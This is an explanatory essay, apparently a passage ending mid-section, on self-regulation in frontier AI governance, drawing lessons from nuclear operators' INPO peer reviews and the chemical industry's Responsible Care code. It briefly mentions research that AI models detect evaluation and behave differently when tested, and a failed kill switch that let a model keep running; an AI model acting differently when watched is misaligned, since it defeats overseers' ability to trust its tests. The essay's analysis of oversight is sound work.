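# Does self-regulating, self-adjusting oversight work? The track record behind AI governance proposals

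## What self-regulating and self-adjusting oversight means, and what would count as a track record

In self-regulation, the firms being overseen, or a body they fund and run, write or enforce the rules. Merchant and craft guilds policed the quality of their own members' goods, and stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have since run similar arrangements. Self-adjusting oversight, a separate idea, changes in strictness or content through a preset rule or an automatic process, without a new decision each time. Both ideas now appear in plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI), and because other industries tried them first, we can check those plans against their record.

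The plans concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would update its tests of AI models "perhaps quarterly to start". By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing their own body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Several large technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. On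 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

Not everyone in the industry wants to start with self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a federal agency that would have the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Outside the industry, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Both sides are predicting how a type of institution will behave once it exists, and history is relevant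 to such predictions.

### Who oversees, and how the oversight changes

Writers on AI governance often treat these two matters as one. *Agile AI governance*, by Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, calls for oversight that adapts continuously. Its examples come from a company's monitoring product and a national testing toolkit in Singapore, and it does not distinguish between them, although it matters a good deal whether a company or a state does the adapting.

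A firm may oversee itself. Many AI companies, for example, publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company promises. The overseer may instead be a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for the members who fund it, often under a government agency. Under delegated oversight, a public regulator keeps its authority but has the regulated firm or a private body carry out the regulator's checks.

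The rules can change when a legislature, agency or board makes a new decision. A scheduled review sets a date in advance on which someone must reconsider them. Under an automatic rule, a formula or software changes the requirement once a measurement crosses a threshold, without a new decision.

| Overseer | Fresh decision | Scheduled review | Automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | OpenAI suspends training of its most capable models to work on safety | A company's board committee reviews compliance with the White House accord by a set date | Software restricts an AI system's access when monitoring data cross a threshold |
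| An industry body | FINRA drafts a new rule for brokers | Hassabis's proposed body replaces outdated tests each quarter | A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a preset percentage |
| A delegate of the state | Congress changes the rules for aircraft makers' employees who certify designs for the regulator | Experts report to California's governor by a set month on the use of private AI auditors | A bank's own risk model recalculates the capital that regulators require |

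Some of these overseers answer to an external backstop, an authority outside the self-regulating group that can punish, overrule or replace it. FINRA can draft its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve them, as law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). California's arrangement for AI is weaker. The state will credential private auditors, but developers don't have to hire one to do business there, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

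Oversight that adjusts quickly does not have to be privately controlled. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for a new public regulator of frontier AI with the power to impose "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the proposed duties would require companies to respond to updated standards as the technology changes. An industry code, by contrast, can go unrevised for years. The argument that AI moves too fast for fixed rules therefore supports adjustable oversight. The case for letting companies do the adjusting has to rest on something else, such as their expertise or the state's unwillingness to act.

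### The parts of a feedback loop

Oversight that adjusts itself depends on a feedback loop, in which someone or something measures a result, compares it with a target and uses the difference to change the action that produced it. With a household thermostat, the target might be 20°C and the decision rule might be to switch the heating on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C. A thermometer provides the measurement, and the boiler is the means of action.

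Each part can fail even when the others work. A thermometer above the radiator will read warm while the far corner of the room is cold. If the boiler has no fuel, the rule triggers on time but no heat follows. Who sets the target also matters, because a landlord who pays the heating bill will tend to choose a lower temperature than the tenant would.

A safety regime for AI has the same parts. Suppose the target is that no company releases a model that would seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that directly before release, so testers use a proxy measure, a substitute such as the model's score on a set of biology tasks. Under the decision rule, a model that scores above a certain level must wait for stronger safeguards. The means of action is whatever authority can hold back the release.

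Under the Hassabis proposal, different parties would hold these parts at different times. The standards body would set the thresholds. It would at first develop its tests in consultation with the AI companies and later build tests they had not seen, since developers can tune a model to a familiar test and raise its score without making it safer. The companies would at first keep the means of action, because they would submit models voluntarily. A model would have to pass to reach the American market only after the protocol had been shown to work.

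The people who do the measuring are often less independent than they appear. A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a firm's claims or controls, whoever pays for it, and in AI the firm usually pays. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, sees a possible conflict of interest in the contracts that evaluators sign with the companies they check, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One of those laws bars an auditor from any job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, Mondaq notes. Whether that rule restricts ordinary contracts between auditors and paying clients, and by how much, will depend on how it is enforced.

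The means of action can fail too. On 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed, and an AI model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Some designs also use a monitor model, an AI system that checks another's outputs or actions, to measure and decide. Schemes for "autonomic governance" would automate the entire loop. The engineers in the September incident provided a second means of action, separate from the automatic one, and a fully automated scheme would need some equivalent.

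Delay causes a different problem, because safety rules that respond to old data can overshoot. A person who feels cold water in an unfamiliar shower makes the same mistake, turning the tap too far because the hot water takes several seconds to arrive, and then turning it too far back. When many firms follow the same rule at once, their identical responses can also enlarge the disturbance that triggered it.

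### When self-regulation arises, and when it works

Private efforts to restrain a dangerous technology are uncommon. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, collected twenty leads and found six efforts that resembled AI development closely enough to study, including physicists' withholding of nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40 and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Such efforts seemed more likely when the danger was visible, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. Support from prominent scientists helped, as did pressure from gatekeepers such as journals and large customers. In synthetic DNA, four companies held 80% of the market, and big pharmaceutical buyers pressed suppliers to screen their orders. Loke describes the ratings used to select the cases as highly subjective. The study covers why self-governance begins,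 not whether it reduces harm.

Researchers disagree about whether joining a self-regulatory scheme changes what firms do. In one account, firms join for the scheme's symbolic value and do little they would not have done anyway. In another, membership creates norms that change how managers behave, even without formal penalties. Much of the empirical work supports a third view, that members improve when somebody can punish them.

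The reason is a collective-action problem. Firms in an industry share the benefit of a good reputation, but each pays for its own precautions, so a firm that skimps saves money and keeps most of the benefit. If compliance costs a firm *c* and the chance of detection is *p*, a firm that cares only about money will comply when the penalty exceeds *c*/*p*. For example, if a precaution costs $1 million and there is a 10% chance that anyone notices its absence, the penalty must exceed $10 million. Expulsion from an industry body may be a much smaller penalty than that if membership is worth little. Small groups of similar firms regulate themselves better because they can watch one another and one member's accident can damage them all.

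### What would count as evidence

A regime's track record is what happened to the harm it was supposed to prevent. Signatures, published policies and completed audits may be necessary, but they only show activity, and a firm can produce all of them without reducing its accident rate. The White House accord's first milestones also measure activity. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Meeting both dates would show that the companies kept their promises about procedure.

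Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga write that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays and smoother dealings with their supervisors, but they cite no study, and Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product they present as an example. Even if they are right, fewer delays benefit the organisation, and the public would still need to know whether monitoring reduces harm.

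Even with outcome data, evaluators must estimate what would have happened without the scheme. Accidents may have been falling for years because equipment was improving. Comparing members with similar firms outside the scheme helps to separate its effect from that trend, but the two groups often differ. Suppose ten careful firms have one accident each per year and ten careless firms have three. If only the careful firms join a scheme that changes nothing, members will have a third as many accidents as non-members. Selection can also make a useful scheme look harmful, when firms with poor records join to gain respectability. Comparing how each group changes over time removes some of this error. Assigning firms to the scheme at random removes more, though regulators seldom allow it.

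Rare disasters are harder still. Suppose that a regime leaves a 2% chance of disaster every year and that the years are independent. The probability of ten quiet years in a row is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

With an annual risk of 2%, a decade would pass quietly about 82% of the time, even though the danger never went away. Under a better regime, with an annual risk of 0.5%, it would pass quietly about 95% of the time. Someone who began with even odds on which regime was in force would, after ten quiet years, put the chance of the safer one at only 54%. By the 95% standard that statisticians commonly use, ten quiet years cannot exclude an annual risk as high as 26%. If the risk were 2%, it would take 149 years for an unbroken quiet run to become improbable by that standard.

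An industry with a hundred plants gathers evidence faster because it accumulates a thousand plant-years in a decade, although a design flaw shared by all the plants would remove much of that advantage. Near misses are more common than disasters and can show whether safeguards are weakening. But the number recorded depends on people's willingness to report them, so it may rise because staff have become more honest.

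### Why older industries, and how AI differs

Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, stockbroking, banking and medical software are useful comparisons because their firms know more about their own operations than the state does, and much of the harm from their failures falls on other people. Each industry has also tried something now proposed for AI. Nuclear operators inspect one another, aircraft makers certify parts of their own designs, and banks calculate the risks that determine their capital requirements. Medical regulators have had to deal with software that changes after approval. Market halts and automatic pension adjustments provide further evidence, on rules that take effect without a new decision. We can ask of each regime who did the measuring, who could punish, how outcomes changed and what would have happened without it.

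The answers will not give a success rate, because famous failures and well-documented successes leave more evidence than the many schemes that quietly achieved little. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asked the same questions about six AI governance arrangements and cautioned that six cases can reveal patterns but cannot establish causes. In that sample, the most capable AI systems were also overseen by the weakest institutions, so Rost could not tell whether capability or poor design explained the strain on those institutions. The same caution applies to comparisons across industries, where the firms with the strictest overseers may also have had the most to lose.

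Evidence from the older industries is weaker when applied to AI, which changes so quickly that Hassabis expects tests to need replacing within months. A ten-year accident record is thin even for a stable technology, and in AI it would cover several generations of different systems.

Few firms work at the frontier, which should make it easier for them to agree on rules and watch one another. But if every leading company adopts a standard, there are almost no similar companies left to compare them with. A handful of dominant firms can also write rules that suit themselves. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

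The lack of an agreed measure of safety may be the most serious difference. OpenAI proposes to base its limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. In its standard form, if the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces that actually occur, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A value of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it up. InfoCom, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Even a reliable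 figure would measure capability, and a regulator would still have to infer danger from it.

Another problem is that recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, according to research that Rost cites. A model's good conduct in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The older industries did not face this problem, because a pressure valve behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room.

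## Nuclear power: operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a fairly minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led to the partial meltdown of a reactor. Badly designed instruments and poor emergency training turned the fault into the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. American support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, and utilities that had nothing to do with the accident suffered for it. All nuclear operators needed licences from the same federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and federal law required them all to contribute if an accident at any plant exhausted that plant's private liability cover.

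That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board consists almost entirely of their own executives. Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant has belonged to it since. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, was the first detailed account of how it worked. One careless company could bring down the rest, however well they ran their own plants, so each had a reason to watch the others. Rees called the result communitarian regulation. Executives who knew one another enforced common standards through persuasion and embarrassment, with the NRC's legal powers in the background. He judged it a surprising success, though he was writing in 1994, before the industry's most serious lapse since Three Mile Island.

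### How the inspections work

INPO's standards go beyond what the law requires. The institute drafts them with help from the companies it will judge, but makes no allowance for individual companies' circumstances, such as their labour agreements. A team visits each plant about every two years to check whether it meets the standards. Around 2010 these visits covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

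A team in 2007 had 15 to 20 members, including senior reactor operators from other utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they could, observed refuelling and start-ups. People who run similar equipment can notice things that an outsider would miss, and they take ideas home to their own plants. INPO depends heavily on people lent by the industry. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities, and expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025, according to the chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

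The team finishes by meeting the utility's chief executive, who receives the plant's score from 1 (excellent) to 5, which INPO defines as performance at which the margin of nuclear safety is "substantially reduced". The public never sees the score, but in INPO's early decades its president displayed the ratings, utility by utility, at an annual meeting of chief executives, so executives whose plants had done badly had to face peers who had seen their scores. The scores are of little use for measuring progress over time because INPO kept raising its standards. As a result, the number of plants in the top two categories had stayed roughly constant by 2007.

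A separate five-member board, on which utilities may hold at most two seats, accredits each plant's training programmes. In 2006 it renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it reviewed and put the other twelve, at two plants, on six months' probation. Both plants spent heavily on improvements and regained full accreditation. The NRC accepts accreditation as evidence that a plant meets the federal training rules, so the board's decisions have a legal weight that INPO's scores lack.

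INPO has also made its oversight partly self-adjusting. It has monitored performance data continuously since 2014, and under a policy it revised in 2021, it gives weaker plants more attention and strong ones only routine contact. INPO now also visits plants midway between full peer reviews. It can start with a team of four for these visits and add people if a plant's record raises concerns.

### Peach Bottom and the limits of private pressure

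INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence. If a company ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive can appeal to the company's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to buy insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

Insurance gives the scores some financial weight in the meantime. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, reads INPO's evaluation reports, and a plant's score influences its premiums. Premiums alone are probably a weak incentive. Liability cover comes from a different insurer with its own safety rating, but its premiums give an idea of the scale. When they averaged about $800,000 a year, a poor safety record could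 add at most 30%, or $240,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $30 per megawatt-hour takes in that much in eight hours, so an executive deciding whether to close a plant for repairs would hardly notice the surcharge. Losing cover would be far more serious, but mainly because the NRC requires operators to be insured.

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed how weak these sanctions were. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the company to change it. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's complaints carried more weight once the plant was closed and losing money. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, took the case against management to the top of the company, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The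 NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

The NRC imposed the penalty in this case, but INPO's chief executives could tell a company's directors, with some authority, that their own chief executive was the problem. That is harder for a government agency to do than to establish that an operator was asleep. Pate and James Ellis, one of his later successors, told a presidential commission in 2010 that INPO had also persuaded companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, during its first 15 years. Because INPO's dealings with its members are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how reluctant those companies were, but all of them knew that the NRC could order the same thing.

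### Davis-Besse and the corrosion nobody found

INPO knew about the problems at Peach Bottom but could not make the company fix them. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC found the problem in time. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid, which reactors of this type carry in their cooling water, had corroded a football-sized cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had developed over several years, during which INPO teams and NRC inspectors visited the plant.

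The NRC came closer than INPO to finding the damage at Davis-Besse. In late 2001, worried by cracks at similar plants, its staff drafted an order that would have closed the plant for inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision.

INPO called Davis-Besse a "defining moment" for the industry and blamed a weak safety culture, in which habits and priorities let people put production ahead of safety. It required every American plant to study the case, and in 2003 it began specialist visits to check for boric acid corrosion. INPO acknowledges that boric acid leaks had caused notable incidents since the early 1980s. The industry had a system for sharing warnings about the hazard, but Davis-Besse's managers did not act on them.

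The usual performance measures could not have revealed the danger, and may have disguised it. A plant that keeps running has high output and few shutdowns, even if managers have kept it running by postponing the inspection that would find a crack. Similarly, in the oil industry, BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period that included the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, attributes the contrast to the fact that BP focused on individual workers' safety and gave too little attention to hazards in the industrial process. INPO now sends smaller teams to plants that perform well, which carries the same risk, because a plant with a hidden defect can have an excellent record until someone finds it.

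### What improved, and why

American plants improved enormously, according to the industry's own figures. An automatic shutdown, or scram, is a useful warning sign because it puts great stress on equipment and many serious accidents could begin with one. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of its maximum possible output.

| Measure for a typical plant | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
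| Capacity factor | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per year | 6 | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | Baseline | About one-seventh of baseline |
| Industrial accident rate | Baseline | About one-seventh of baseline |

These figures come from INPO's 2007 report. Ellis gave the 2010 commission slightly different ones, with seven shutdowns a year in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in radiation dose, but they show the same improvement. The gains have mostly lasted. At the end of 2024 radiation doses and accident rates were close to their lowest ever, according to the NRC's report, although shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. The industry also wants to halve consequential equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level, which INPO concedes "is proving to be challenging".

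INPO's contribution is much harder to measure. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period that INPO began work. The risk of unplanned outages fell substantially afterwards, but the timing does not show how much each contributed. Operators were also gaining experience with their reactors, many of which had been new in 1980.

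A change in the electricity market allowed a cleaner test of one rival explanation. From the late 1990s about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Many people expected the new owners to neglect safety. In Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change at those that were not:

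effect of sale = (sold plants after − sold plants before) − (unsold plants after − unsold plants before)

For example, if unsafe events fell from 10 to 5 at sold plants and from 10 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of a sale would be a reduction of 2. The estimate therefore excludes trends common to both groups, including any improvement that INPO produced equally in both.

Safety at the sold plants did not deteriorate and, if anything, improved. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although Hausman warns that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. She cites work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that output rose by 10 percentage points after the same sales. Her explanation is that an idle reactor cost a competitive owner a lot in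 lost profit, whereas regulated utilities could often pass their costs on to customers. Profit can therefore explain part of the later improvement, but not gains made before the plants were sold, and half of the sales took place in 2001 or later.

Hausman's explanation also assumes a regulator that will close an unsafe plant, and critics doubted that the NRC was that strict. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing across at least 62 plants. It says that the NRC had treated some of these issues as "resolved" as early as 1978. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes tougher enforcement after the accident, followed by pressure from a Republican Congress in the 1990s. Davis-Besse's reactor lid was corroding during those years. If the critics were right,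 the NRC was a weaker backstop than the success story suggests, and the industry's good statistics were a poor guide to how well it was handling known hazards.

The best evidence for INPO itself comes from its narrower campaigns. Between 1999 and 2003, shutdowns caused by main generator faults rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. INPO began specialist generator visits in 2004, and by 2007 the trend had levelled off. It suspended the visits when performance improved, then resumed monitoring in 2016 after reliability problems reappeared. That sequence suggests the visits helped. But INPO steps in when results are unusually bad, and such results tend to improve anyway, so we should discount its many stories of reversed trends.

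Even people inside the industry do not credit INPO alone. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, lists the utilities, the NRC and INPO as causes of the improvement. INPO's Jeff Place says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit". INPO probably made plants safer, mainly by improving training and spreading lessons between plants. Nobody has shown by how much, and the evidence does not support the claim that INPO would have worked without the NRC.

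### Are AI companies hostages of one another?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science that the largest AI companies are now in the same position as nuclear operators after 1979. One firm's recklessness may push others to follow, and a serious accident could discredit them all. He proposes that they evaluate one another's models before release and share safety information, with the state as "background enforcer". *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws on nuclear power, as well as aviation, to argue that industry groups can use AI firms' expertise to reduce risk.

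The claim about reputation is plausible but only partly right. A catastrophe at one AI company could bring regulation on all of them, much as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but a smaller failure might send that company's customers to a rival. AI companies therefore share an interest in preventing disasters, but they can also gain from one another's smaller failures. Utilities in 1979 had little to gain this way, because most had a local monopoly and their customers could not switch to another utility.

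Because the utilities had local monopolies, they also had little to lose by helping one another. They went on sharing information after competition arrived, which suggests that monopoly was not essential. But reactors all produce the same electricity, and a plant that learns how to avoid a pump failure takes few customers from its neighbour. In AI, a visiting team would examine the product on which the companies compete. The oil industry faced this objection when the Deepwater Horizon commission cited INPO as a model. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that cooperation among oil executives raised antitrust concerns that regulated utilities had largely escaped, and that companies would worry about exposing proprietary information.

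The utilities' shared lessons were useful because their plants had similar equipment. When one plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, others could check their own generators before they failed. American plants were filing more than 2,000 such reports a year by 2007, and airlines run a comparable exchange of safety data. Some of this could carry over to AI models, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on another. Repairs may not carry over so easily, because a company that learns of a fault in a rival's model may have no equivalent part to inspect.

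Secrecy would be a larger problem in AI than it was in nuclear power. INPO argues, probably correctly, that staff speak frankly to its teams because the findings stay private. The public can tolerate secret scores because the NRC also inspects the plants and publishes much of what it finds. If AI models underwent confidential peer review without a public inspector also checking them, outsiders would have only the companies' word that the reviews were strict.

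Some writers hope insurers could provide the missing discipline. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can reduce harm overall if they inspect their clients, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. These measures have to outweigh moral hazard, which arises because a company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. He thinks insurers have large scope to reduce harm in frontier AI, because a developer may lack the money to pay for a catastrophe and so has too little reason to prevent one. His preferred arrangement resembles the nuclear one. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few leading developers against catastrophic losses only. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.

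Sceptics reply that insurers have often priced risks too low to win business, or accepted superficial compliance from their clients. A mutual with no competitors would have less need to underprice risk, but its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline. It would also need reliable inspections to set sensible prices. Nuclear insurers could read INPO's reports, but AI has no equivalent yet. Trout himself expects no such insurer to emerge unless the law requires developers to buy cover.

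The largest difference is that the utilities also had a regulator that could close their plants. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, admired INPO but wanted any copy of it to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). His commission concluded that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing would have no such backing. If one of its members behaved as Philadelphia Electric did in the 1980s, the others could criticise or expel it, but it could still release models.

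## Industrial pollution: a voluntary code and an experiment with auditors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Chemical makers were therefore in much the same position as the nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, and they too adopted a common code, but unlike the utilities they had no regulator ready to back it up.

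### What the companies promised

Canadian producers introduced the code, called Responsible Care, in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals. Trade associations rarely regulate their members' environmental practices. Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, finds that they have done so only in industries that people regard as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

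Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes required procedures, not results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target. A company could comply by redesigning a production line or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

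Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for falling short of the code. This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice shown its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

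With no outside check, companies with poor records could join for the respectability (adverse selection), and members could adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive work (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists both among the main obstacles to self-regulation. Optimists expected shared advice and peer pressure to outweigh these problems.

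### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, they did not simply add up the pounds. They calculated each plant's emissions as

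*E* = Σ (pounds of chemical *c* released ÷ reporting threshold for *c*).

The threshold is the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government, and it is lower for more dangerous substances. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

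Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and neighbours to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

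King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership did harm. In a second analysis they compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between companies that join and those that don't. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. However, this method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox could say with more confidence that they had found no sign of a benefit.

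In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) covered a longer period and reached a more negative conclusion. They used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of progress.

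To deal with selection, they looked for instruments, which are circumstances that make a company more likely to join but don't directly change pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has already done some of the work. The same pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana, so any effect it has there should come through membership.

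Here is the calculation in its simplest form, with invented numbers. Suppose that members own 60% of the plants whose sister plants are under pressure and 40% of other plants. If pollution is 2% higher in the first group, the estimated effect of membership is

2% ÷ (0.60 − 0.40) = 10%.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used several instrumental variables at once. For companies with only one plant, they relied on whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and on how common membership was in its part of the industry.

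The method fails if an instrument affects pollution other than through a company's decision to join Responsible Care. One of the instruments was whether a company's other plants were in dirty lines of business. If such companies are more likely to join and also run all their plants carelessly, the method will wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to Responsible Care. The economists' statistical tests did not reject their instruments, but such tests cannot prove an instrument valid.

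The size of the estimate also depends on the sample and the method. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The average effect was not statistically significant, and its plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7–9%. The evidence that Responsible Care increased pollution is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not reduce pollution much.

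The draft also shows how misleading the raw figures could be, because the members' advantage disappeared once the economists compared similar plants. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by only 2.6% a year at other plants. But the members had started out dirtier, and dirty plants tend to improve faster whether or not they are members, because they still have cheap improvements to make.

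The programme may have done better with accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. An explosion stops production and can embarrass the whole industry, so a company has its own reasons to take advice on preventing one. Cutting routine emissions saves it less money, and fewer people notice if it fails to cut them. That would explain why advice and peer pressure worked for accidents but not for emissions, though neither study tests this.

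### Adding a certificate

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would require third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body. Many critics had wanted this remedy, and it allowed economists to study the programme with and without an outside check.

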